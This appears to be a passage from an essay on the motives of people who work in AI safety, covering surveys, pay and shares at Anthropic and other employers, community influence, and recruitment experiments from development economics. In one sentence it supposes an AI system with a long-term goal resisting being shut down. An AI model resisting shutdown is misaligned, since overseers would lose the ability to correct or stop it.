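More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, which is consistent with a real fear of the technology. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at nearly any intellectual task) within five years. They were therefore probably less likely to fear dying soon than the researchers who spoke out in September 2026. The alignment researchers were most enthusiastic about testing models and studying their inner workings. AE Studio suspected that these topics attract people because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious results, but it favours neglected approaches and so has a stake in that explanation.

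Open Philanthropy asked instead what had influenced people's careers. Between September and November 2020 it surveyed people whom its staff and advisers expected to do especially valuable work, most of them involved or interested in longtermist causes. At most 217 people answered any one question. Eli Rose reported in *Introduction & Takeaways* how respondents divided the credit for increasing the good they expected to do. By one measure, about 40% went to organisations, 30% to particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion platforms. A few individuals received as much credit as whole organisations, for help such as advice and introductions. This gives some support to the claim that one person can have a large effect, though only on other people's careers.

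Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023 to find out whether its grants had worked. According to the foundation's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, each of the two surveys reached a few hundred people at most, including promising newcomers and staff at AI companies and non-profits. The answers to the foundation's questions are little help in understanding motives, because someone can credit a book with changing their career without saying whether it made them frightened, curious or ashamed of their old job.

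No later survey appears to have asked people in the field directly why they do the work. Existing surveys cover a few hundred people from closely connected circles, who either volunteered or were invited by a major funder. Rose warns that the 2020 survey mostly recorded success stories, because it missed people whom these ideas had driven away. The share of the field that holds each reason can't be estimated from these surveys, all of which predate the summer of 2026.

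### How unusual the concern is

For comparison, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger survey of AI researchers in general. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6% and analyses 4,260 responses. The survey asked respondents to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories.

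| Main worry about AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The last two rows are the closest to takeover and together account for at most 7.4% of the answers, or less if some answers fell into both. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share for existential risk was about the same in universities as in industry. Of the researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named such worries, compared with 1% of those who did not.

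The question allowed only one main worry, so it probably understates how many researchers take the danger seriously. A researcher might put the chance of a takeover at 5% and still name misinformation, which is already doing harm. The people who replied may also differ from the large majority who did not. Opinion may have changed since 2024, when AI agents had not yet attacked a company. Even so, only a small minority of AI researchers made takeover their main concern, which raises the question of how they came to it.

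### Learning the reasons from other people

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, with its own values and ways of deciding what is true. Its members sustain it through online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

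Ahmed and her co-authors illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates about humanity's future and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. After joining a company that builds language models, the student reads safety papers that members of the same community have posted online. The student learns to worry about extinction and to talk about it, which C. Wright Mills would have called acquiring a vocabulary of motive.

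Ahmed and her co-authors are concerned that the community fuses moral convictions with factual claims. A newcomer may learn, as a single idea, that AI could soon end humanity and that a good person would devote a career to preventing it, and never examine the two claims separately. Members of the community now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where their ideas influence decisions that affect everyone else.

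The Open Philanthropy survey fits this account. Respondents first encountered effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20. The strongest influences on them included 80,000 Hours, university groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote early on about the dangers of AI. Groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received between 40% and 55% of the credit that respondents gave to groups. But Open Philanthropy had looked for people in these circles, so it was bound to find such influences. 80,000 Hours, itself one of these influences, similarly says that student groups can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field.

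AE Studio's results suggest that effective altruists overestimate how far their community has persuaded its members. Respondents predicted that their peers would rate the promise of work on AI and other existential risks at 4.43 out of 5. The actual average was 3.84, and global health and animal welfare rated higher. However, the survey of effective altruists excluded technical alignment researchers, whom the arguments had presumably persuaded most.

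People can sincerely hold a reason they learned from others. A nurse who learned at college why clean hands matter can care about it deeply. Carlsmith read and argued about AI risk among people who took it seriously, but he also spent years examining the case himself. His team at Open Philanthropy tried to write its reports so that a reader who distrusted the team could say where it had gone wrong. When he later worked through the most promising plan he knew for making superintelligence safe, he became more pessimistic.

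Agreement is less informative when people have learned from the same sources. If a thousand people fear an AI takeover after reading the same few authors, an outsider should not count their views as a thousand independent judgements.

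## Money, status and belonging as motives

A person who fears an AI takeover may also want to be rich, to be admired, or to stay close to friends who share the fear. People rarely say much about these motives when they explain their careers, although Carlsmith admitted that his salary and shares at Anthropic might influence him. Observers have to infer the motives from what people do, and the sums now on offer have made many observers suspicious.

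### Money

Safety research can pay very well, even at a non-profit. In 2026 Redwood Research advertised up to $850,000 a year for researchers, according to *Redwood Research*, a page on the 80,000 Hours job board. The table compares this with Anthropic's pay for engineers, taken from Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. It also includes two undated adverts, FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, as copied by Accel, an investor.

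| Employer | Job | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research (non-profit) | Researcher | $350,000–850,000 |
| Redwood Research (non-profit) | IT systems administrator | $250,000–300,000 |
| Redwood Research (non-profit) | People operations lead | $200,000–250,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Staff software engineer | $320,000–405,000 |
| FAR.AI (non-profit) | Research scientist | $120,000–190,000 |

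Redwood is very small, with at most ten employees according to the job board, and FAR.AI's salary range shows how widely pay differs among non-profits. But METR also competes with the companies on pay, offering base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page. Pay has also risen. In an earlier advert, Redwood offered its operations staff $100,000 to $170,000.

Non-profits cannot offer shares, which at Anthropic are now worth far more than salaries. The company sold stock to the public in November 2026 at $83 a share. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (Fore, 2026) reported that, at that price, the average stake of the company's 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million.

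Employees vary widely around that average. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* gives two estimates of how many became rich. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 600 hold more than $100 million each and about 5,100 hold more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have $1 million or more, but it counts only vested shares, which employees have already earned outright. When employees joined matters more than their rank. Options granted up to 2023 let their holders buy shares for an average of 52 cents, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, so an assistant hired then may be richer than a senior researcher hired in 2026.

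How much money someone made is a poor guide to why they joined. The people who gained most joined Anthropic when it was small and its shares might have become worthless. Most current staff joined later (Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024), when it was much clearer that they might become rich.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported in August, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* collected some of the jokes people made online in response, along with a more serious point from the engineer Gergely Orosz that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company. An employer that pays the most will attract people who want the most pay, however it describes its mission. Some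 candidates now spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for Anthropic's interviews. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company may ask candidates in these interviews how they would feel if its shares became worthless.

The best-known evidence against the financial explanation comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta was offering AI researchers packages of $100 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that many of his staff turned these offers down and that some would not talk to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Anthropic did not raise anyone's pay in response. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) also gives the share of recent hires that each company had kept: 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

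A declined offer is better evidence than an interview answer, but these refusals are hard to interpret. The account comes from Amodei, who was competing with Meta for staff. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is only two percentage points. Amodei himself gave a mixed explanation, telling John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint that the refusals came from "true belief in the mission and belief in the upside of the equity".

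The second belief turned out to be correct. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from longer-serving staff at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. At the 2026 sale the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 24 times as much. A stake worth $4 million in 2025 would have grown to nearly $100 million, less some dilution from new shares issued in between. Nobody could be sure of that in 2025, and people who leave a company can usually keep their vested shares, so they would have given up only the unvested ones. Still, a researcher who cared only about money could reasonably have refused Meta. In International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, similarly says that so few people leave Anthropic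 because staff understood what they could lose by going.

What people do with their money can also indicate their motives. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share-donation scheme and have pledged about $23 billion. That is a little under a tenth of what staff hold. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones, which makes giving unusually attractive. The seven founders have promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price. They can change their minds, and if they keep the promise, each will have about $4 billion left.

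Someone who wanted only to be rich would have little reason to make such pledges, except to improve their reputation. But a generous person need not be worried about AI takeover, and the money may go to global health or animal welfare. Amodei was interested in giving before he was rich. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the two discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students sharing a car.

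### Fear of being left without a stake

Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley culture, described a more anxious financial motive to 80,000 Hours in June 2026. Many young technology workers talk about a "permanent underclass" of people who own no part of the AI industry and whose labour will be worth little once AI can do their jobs. Sun says the phrase is partly a joke and few people believe it literally, but many have told her privately that this worry led them to seek jobs at AI companies. A friend of hers, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley, said that about half of her year group had decided to finish early to take such jobs and had chosen dissertation topics to suit the companies.

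Sun's evidence comes from conversations, many of them off the record, so it can't show how common the motive is. It may reveal things a survey would miss, because people will say privately that they want a share of the profits when they wouldn't write it in an essay. Axios found a related worry among researchers, some of whom think AI will soon automate their work and want to earn as much as possible before it does.

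Wanting shares in an AI company is easily mistaken for concern about takeover, because both rest on the belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful. A recruit can describe the dangers fluently and sincerely while taking the job for the shares. But shares are valuable only while humans control property, so anyone who joins mainly to own some is betting that no takeover will happen. Such a person also has no reason to prefer a safety team to a capabilities team.

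Sun describes researchers who join a company hoping to make AI safer and think they may as well secure their own future too.

### Status and glory

An executive recruiter told Axios that researchers change jobs partly for money and partly from "some ego about changing the world". People in the field have said much the same. In one online discussion, a participant said he knew people working on capabilities and people working on safety, and that both groups included some who thought international agreement on AI was hopeless and some who thought it possible. All four kinds of people, he said, had an argument for why their beliefs led to their jobs. He then listed less lofty reasons for working on capabilities, such as the fun of the problems or the pleasure of having built something that millions of people use.

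Another participant replied that most of these reasons came down to status and power, since anyone who wanted only hard problems could do mathematics. Others preferred the word "glory", meaning the chance to create a new kind of intelligence with brilliant people and gain money, fame and power from it. Someone else suggested that the motive was meaning, and that a person can find a tragic sort of purpose in trying and failing to build dangerous AI safely, but much less in campaigning for a policy that everybody knew would never pass.

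One participant objected that he had enjoyed training AI models long before the subject was fashionable, without being paid or publishing anything. Someone replied that interest and glory are hard to separate, because even pure mathematicians find a problem more interesting if it might help settle a famous conjecture.

Thousands of people apply for research fellowships, while employers struggle to hire people to run them. A strong desire for glory could explain this, since research is more visible and heroic than the duller work of running a fellowship. But research also pays more and is more enjoyable for many people, so the pattern fits several motives. Researchers tell Axios that they want influence over what their companies build, but they would need that influence whether they hoped to prevent a takeover or to become famous.

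The status that safety work brings depends on the audience. According to Sun, start-up founders and investors use "doomer" as an insult, while other technical people respect technical safety researchers, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton share the researchers' concern. In journalism and policy, she says, people mock or distrust those who talk about existential risk. Someone seeking status would therefore do better in technical safety research than in campaigning or reporting. The status explanation is weakest for people who joined when most academics considered the subject eccentric, although even they could win the admiration of a small group.

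### Belonging

Members of that small group are often friends and housemates as well as colleagues. Qureshi, who interviewed Sun, described AI people who live together, read the same books, go to the same parties and use the same jargon. Researchers can also work near the people who decide on grants. In an older recruitment post, Redwood Research described Constellation, an office it ran for organisations that shared its longtermist outlook. Staff of the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, often worked there.

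People at AI companies have close ties too. Amodei founded Anthropic with his sister and five others, several of them old friends or colleagues. He gave all seven founders the same number of shares, though nearly everyone advised against it. He told Collison that the founders' long-standing trust in one another had helped the company keep its values as it grew.

A researcher in such a circle who concluded that takeover was very unlikely might lose a job, friends and a place to live within a few months. Many people would put off examining a doubt for that reason, though few would consciously pretend to believe something. A company can exert the same pressure in the other direction, as Carlsmith recognised when he worried about drifting towards his colleagues' views.

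Belonging explains why people keep a belief better than it explains why they first adopt it, and it doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed late in a career spent mostly outside this community. Researchers could measure its effect by following people who move away or change jobs and checking whether their estimates of the danger fall, but surveys of the field have mostly reached people who are still in it.

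### The argument from self-interest

Sceptics combine these motives into an argument that people talk about takeover because they benefit from it. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, makes this case in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. He argues that frightening claims can persuade governments to burden a company's competitors with regulation, especially those that release their models openly. The claims can impress investors, who infer that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. They attract attention with little effort, and they let a company or politician pose as a saviour. They can also create customers for businesses that help others comply with safety laws.

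Ng also describes how warnings can escalate without anyone being dishonest. Someone gives a mild warning, receives praise or attention, and gives a stronger one. After several rounds, they keep going because they want to be consistent with their past statements. He concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, reply that the warnings came before the money. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that they and others were warning about AI years before the leading companies existed. They say they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against making AI systems ever larger. This is a good answer for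 a few early figures, but a weaker one for the much larger number who joined once good salaries were available. Ng's point about consistency could apply to the early figures too.

Some people have also given up money because of the danger. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before the share sale. He may have kept valuable shares, but someone who was only pretending to be concerned would have had good reason to stay longer.

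Anthropic's filing for its share sale also counts against the claim that fear attracts investors. A company that believed this would presumably put the fear in its sales document, but the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. Financial journalists had joked before the filing about how awkward the subject would be. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor".

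Recruits may be the more important audience. Sun says that an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care a lot, because many of the best researchers do care and would otherwise work elsewhere. She also says that AI companies spent their first five years talking mainly to investors and potential staff, and the public overheard. The sceptics could therefore be right about some executives, because the researchers' sincerity gives those executives a reason to pretend.

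Self-interest can also lead people to deny the danger. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has an interest in light regulation. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei accused Huang of an "outrageous lie" when Huang questioned his reasons for supporting stricter rules. Ng runs AI businesses and openly favours open-source models.

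In an online debate about Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all human work, each side was accused of letting money influence its views, and each cited its past in defence. Mechanize's founders had published an essay rejecting Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments, and a reader suggested that the prospect of profit had affected their reasoning. Another reader replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and might have to stop paying him if he decided that AI was safe. One of Mechanize's founders said he had been publishing his doubts since 2023, before he thought of starting a company. Yudkowsky said that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He had already changed MIRI's purpose twice, the first time in 2001, when he told its main backer that building AI quickly might be unsafe. These histories make it less likely that money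 created either man's opinion, but the two opinions contradict each other, so the histories can't establish who is right.

### Motives and truth

A person's motive for making a claim affects how much a listener can learn from the fact that they made it, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. For example, fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm salesmen profit from people's fear of it.

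Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and then an expert warns of it. The listener's new estimate should be

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

where a is the chance that this expert would give the warning if the danger were real, and b is the chance that they would give it if the danger were not. The figures below are invented.

| Expert | a | b | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
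| Has nothing to gain or lose | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Gains by warning | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 3% | 53% |

The warning from the expert who gains by it is almost worthless as evidence, because that expert would probably have given it anyway. It doesn't push the estimate below the original 10%, because learning that someone profits from a claim only takes away a reason to believe it. The warning from the expert who loses by it is the most persuasive, but that expert's silence would be weak evidence of safety, since they would keep quiet 70% of the time even if the danger were real.

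Real speakers seldom fit a single category. Evan Hubinger warned about extinction while working at Anthropic, two months before the company sold its shares. If the warning had scared investors, he and his colleagues would have lost money. He may also have gained respect from people whose opinion he values.

People's motives matter when listeners have to take their word for something, but can be ignored when listeners can check the argument themselves. Anyone can consider whether a system with a long-term goal would have reason to resist being shut down, and the answer doesn't depend on who raised the question. But outsiders can't see how a company's unreleased models behave, or whether its leaders would stop if they thought the next model was too dangerous, so a recruit choosing between employers has to rely on claims about both.

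As a reporter, Sun checks whether people with no financial interest share the AI companies' concerns. She finds that independent experts are also concerned about AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concludes that this concern is probably not hype. For takeover risk, independent experts would ideally also come from outside the community's social circle, since friendship can influence people who have no financial interest.

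### Telling mixed motives from pretence

Someone with mixed motives wants to prevent an AI takeover and also wants money, status or friends. A pretender wants only money, status or friends, and talks about takeover to get them. Both will accept a high salary for interesting work among people they like, so taking the job doesn't distinguish them. Their behaviour should differ when preventing a takeover conflicts with getting the other things they want.

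One sign of sincerity is whether people keep saying the same thing when it stops being useful to them. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he listed his concerns about AI to Congress in 2023, he left that one out. He may have changed his mind, or judged that politicians would not take it seriously. A single omission proves little, but someone who regularly changes their stated fears to suit the audience is probably pretending.

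Choices that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of motive, if the sacrifice was real. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology without restriction and lost government contracts. It also limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Yet Axios doubts that these decisions reduced the company's overall revenue, because its app went to the top of the US download charts after the dispute with the military. Individuals' sacrifices are sometimes easier to see. A researcher might delay a launch that would have raised the value of their own shares, or give a promising idea to a rival group that can pursue it faster.

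A third sign is how people respond when they learn that their work is not reducing the danger. Someone who cares about preventing takeover, even if they have other motives too, should at least consider moving to another project, even a duller or less prestigious one. Someone who only pretends to care has no reason to move unless colleagues stop being impressed.

Anthropic's share sale will soon provide an unusually large test of motives. Most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. After that, thousands of people will be able to stop working, and researchers could record who stays, who moves to lower-paid safety work and which causes they donate to. People could stay for many reasons, but a move from a capabilities team to a small non-profit in another city would be hard to explain by any motive except concern about the danger from AI.

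## How a stated mission changes who applies

An employer's job advertisements affect which people in the field apply, though the employer can do little to change those people's motives. Economists have tested this by varying the advertisements for real jobs, mostly for village health workers, government staff and online freelancers. None of the experiments described here involved AI researchers. The experiments' results conflict on whether good pay and career prospects drive away people who care about the mission, which matters a great deal to a safety organisation.

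### What a shared mission is worth

A standard model of the subject comes from Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). A worker takes on a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs the worker e²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. The employer cannot see the effort but can pay a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. A worker who believes in the mission also gets satisfaction from success, worth θ in the same units as the bonus. The worker chooses e to maximise

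e(b + θ) − e²/2

Raising effort slightly brings an expected gain of b + θ per unit and costs e per unit, so the worker stops where the two are equal:

e = b + θ

To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must offer a bonus of 0.2 to a worker with θ = 0.3. A worker with θ = 0, who cares only about money, needs a bonus of 0.5.

The employer would not want the same effort from both. Suppose success is worth 0.7 to the employer and neither worker has a good offer elsewhere. Leaving aside any fixed wage, the employer expects to gain (0.7 − b)(b + θ), which is highest when b = (0.7 − θ)/2.

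| Worker | Best bonus | Effort | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in the mission (θ = 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Cares only about money (θ = 0) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

In the model, the worker who believes in the mission works harder for a smaller bonus and is worth twice as much to the employer. A bigger bonus makes any given worker try harder, but the organisations that pay big bonuses have workers who care less about the mission. Someone comparing mission-driven organisations could therefore find the least effort where bonuses are biggest, and wrongly conclude that bonuses do harm.

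Belief in the mission lets an employer pay a fixed amount below the market rate, but the employer still has to raise its pay when that rate rises. If profit-seeking firms offer a bonus of 0.5, a mission-driven employer has to offer the believer at least 0.2, since the satisfaction is worth the other 0.3. If the firms raise their bonus to 0.7, the mission-driven employer has to offer at least 0.4. This fits the behaviour of non-profits such as METR, which has to advertise salaries close to those at AI companies.

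The value of θ depends on the employer as well as the worker. Two doctors may both want to save lives but disagree about how to treat patients, and each will get more satisfaction at a hospital that shares their view. Besley and Ghatak therefore expect productivity to rise when workers sort themselves among organisations with different missions. An employer can also move its mission towards what a worker wants, but it does better with a worker who already agrees. But an organisation full of people who agree is hard to change. A research group that recruited everyone on the basis of one theory of how an AI takeover would happen might struggle to drop the theory if the evidence contradicted it.

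In the model, all workers are equally able and employers can see which ones believe in the mission. Recruiters can't rely on either assumption.

### Career or community

In 2010 Zambia's government was creating a new civil service job, the community health assistant, to do village work that charities and volunteers had mostly done. Officials hoped the prospect of promotion would attract skilled people, but feared it would attract people with little interest in their neighbours. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, tested this with two recruitment posters, each used in half of the 48 participating districts. One urged readers to "gain skills and boost your career" and listed more senior jobs the role could lead to. The other asked "Want to serve your community?" and listed benefits to family and neighbours. Neither mentioned pay, and the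 entry requirements were the same.

The posters drew 2,457 applications for 334 posts, and 1,585 eligible applicants came to an interview and filled in a questionnaire. Those who had seen the career poster had exam results about a fifth of a standard deviation better than the others. 25% of them hoped for a more senior health job within a few years, compared with 19% of the others. They also scored a little lower on a measure of attachment to their community, although chance could explain that gap. The gap disappeared among the applicants with the best exam results in each place.

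Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to what applicants could earn elsewhere. Able people had better alternatives than a village health job, so those who wanted it probably cared about the village. Career prospects made the job worth considering for more of these people. Those prospects also attracted less able people who mainly wanted a career, but the hiring panels weighted skill heavily and seldom chose them.

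All the recruits then trained together for a year and heard the same information about promotion. To check that this had evened out their expectations, the researchers asked each recruit to divide 50 beans among cards naming possible benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from career districts put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the others did, but after training there was no significant difference. Since the incentives were now the same, any later difference in their work probably came from who had been recruited. Recruits from career districts made 29% more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the places they served.

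Few recruits had used the promised career ladder by 2019. Only five of the original 307 had applied to train for a higher post, and the ministry had given three of them study leave. James Wintrup's 2021 article "Promising careers?" criticised the experiment as an example of the harm that randomised trials can do. Ashraf and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood the experiment.

### Pay as a clue about the job

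An experiment in Uganda found the opposite. The charity BRAC was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households to give advice, check on pregnant women and sell goods such as soap and salt. BRAC pays them no wage, but they keep a margin on what they sell, and some earn many times more than others. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, used this variation to describe the same job in three truthful ways. In some villages, leaflets said that promoters earned up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), the most any existing promoter made. In others, the leaflets gave the average, 30,000 shillings, or the minimum, 7,000.

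The high figure raised the number of applicants from about two per vacancy to about three and changed who applied. According to Deserranno's thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw the high figure as when they saw the low one, while women who had volunteered were 36% less likely. BRAC looked for candidates who valued the job's effect on the community, but it could choose only from those who had applied. When Deserranno invited the new promoters to make a private donation to a health charity, those recruited with the high figure gave 55% less.

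Promoters recruited with the high figure were also 14 percentage points more likely to leave within two years than those recruited with the low one. Overall, 27% of promoters left in that time. Some probably left because they earned less than they had expected. But when Deserranno took account of how prosocial the women were, the effect on leaving shrank by 40%. More prosocial promoters also visited more households and carried out more checks on mothers.

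To find out why pay had put some women off, she ran a second experiment with about 6,800 women in other villages, who read the same leaflets and answered questions without being invited to apply. Of those who saw the low figure, 40% thought that promoters did the job mainly to earn money. The share was about seven percentage points higher among those who saw the high figure. Women who knew neither BRAC nor the job had taken the earnings as a clue to what the work was like. BRAC has since changed its recruiting to stress that the role is voluntary and play down the earnings, according to *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials.

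Mexico's government recruited 350 community development agents in 2011. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, arranged for 65 recruitment sites to advertise a salary of 5,000 pesos a month and for another 41 to advertise 3,750. All 2,254 applicants took an exam that covered intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. Applicants at the better-paid sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and 0.09 higher on motivation for public service, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. Higher pay also raised the acceptance rate for job offers from 43% to 58%, but nobody studied how well the recruits did the job.

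### Good works as a selling point

Other experiments kept the job the same but told some applicants about the employer's good works, which companies call corporate social responsibility. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a firm to recruit real workers and collected data on more than 1,100 job seekers. Advertising the firm's social responsibility attracted 25% more applicants, about the same increase as a 36% wage rise would have. The advertising and higher wages also worked better together than separately.

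The wage comparison is close to what other studies have found. In Mexico, a 33% rise in pay went with 26% more applicants, though that increase could have been due to chance. *Wage Information and Applicant Selection* (Balgova, Hensel and colleagues, 2023) found that 10% higher pay went with about 7% more applicants where real advertisements stated the pay. A mission statement that has the same effect as a 36% pay rise costs an employer much less, which gives employers a reason to exaggerate.

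Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested whether people ask for less pay when they learn about an employer's social responsibility. On Elance, a website where freelancers bid for work, a real start-up invited bids for a short job and told some freelancers about its social responsibility. Those freelancers bid 44% less on average than the others. In a similar experiment with a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks, the message hardly changed how much the average worker asked for. The best performers normally wanted more money than other workers, but gave up the extra when they received the message.

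A lower bid doesn't prove that a worker is generous. Burbano's survey of the workers on Mechanical Turk suggested that they took the message as a sign that the company was trustworthy and would treat them fairly, which a selfish person would also want. An AI company that talks about its responsibilities may likewise attract both people who care about takeover and people who simply expect it to be a pleasant place to work.

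Such messages can also affect behaviour after hiring. List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 3,000 people for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the firm used corporate social responsibility. Further tests pointed to "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done something good, in this case helping a good cause, allow themselves to do something bad.

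### Why the results differ

Applicants' prior beliefs explain part of the disagreement. An advertisement can change people's minds only if it contains something they didn't already know. Zambians already knew that health workers served the community, because volunteers had been doing so for years, but the career prospects were new to them. Elizabeth Linos found in 2018 that appeals to service did little for police recruitment, perhaps because most people already think of policing as a public service. The freelancers in Burbano's experiments knew nothing about the companies, so a short message could make a large difference.

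The same reasoning applies to pay. In Uganda the job was unfamiliar and combined charity with selling, so people took high earnings as a sign that it was mostly selling. The highest figure on the leaflets there was nearly 30 times the lowest. In Mexico the employer was the government, the job had no commercial side, and the two salaries differed by a third. Deserranno argues that people don't judge what a job is like from its pay when they already know the job and the recruiter. In that case better pay attracts people who want money without putting off those who want to help.

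The effect of higher pay also depends on the population. In the model that Dal Bó and colleagues use, higher pay always attracts abler people, but it attracts more public-spirited people only if ability and public spirit tend to go together in the population, as they may have among the young, fairly well-educated Mexicans who applied. The Ugandan women had similar levels of education, so higher pay could do less to attract more skilled applicants and make up for the loss of motivation.

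The experiments also measured different things. The Zambian researchers found the benefit only by following the recruits into the villages. If they had looked only at the average applicant, they might have reported a trade-off between talent and concern for the community. Anyone who only counted applicants would have considered the Ugandan advertisement with the high figure a success. Recruitment is also only one way to improve performance. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found that community monitoring and financial incentives both mattered among agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone, but they reported "no good news" on recruitment.

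### What carries over to AI safety

The Zambian result is reassuring for a safety organisation that pays less than its rivals. A strong machine learning researcher who applies for a $150,000 job at a non-profit, and could earn several times as much at an AI company, probably has some reason besides money. The organisation can therefore advertise good training and career prospects without much fear that its best applicants will be indifferent to the mission. It should worry more about weaker applicants, for whom the job may be the best on offer.

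This reassurance does not extend to the AI companies, because it depends on able applicants having a better offer to turn down. If a company pays more than anyone else, even a very able researcher who cares only about money would want the job. Hiring only the most talented applicants, which worked in Zambia, would not screen for concern about takeover there. The company would need another way to identify applicants who have that concern, and so would a non-profit that matches company salaries.

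Applicants probably learn little new about a famous AI company from its high pay, but high pay might mislead them about a new non-profit. Someone who has never heard of the organisation and sees a $500,000 salary could conclude that it is a commercial venture with a charitable name. A sentence explaining that the salary is meant to compete with AI companies might prevent this, though nobody appears to have tested one. Leaving the salary out is a poor solution, because Balgova and colleagues found that stating the pay attracted applicants with better non-cognitive skills and similar cognitive skills.

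The 25% rise in applications matters less to this field than it would to most employers. Research fellowships already receive thousands of applications for a few places, and another thousand would mostly add to the work of reviewing them. A message about the mission is useful there only if it changes who applies. It may help more with the operations and management jobs that safety organisations find hard to fill, since good candidates often come from outside the field and may never have heard of such work.

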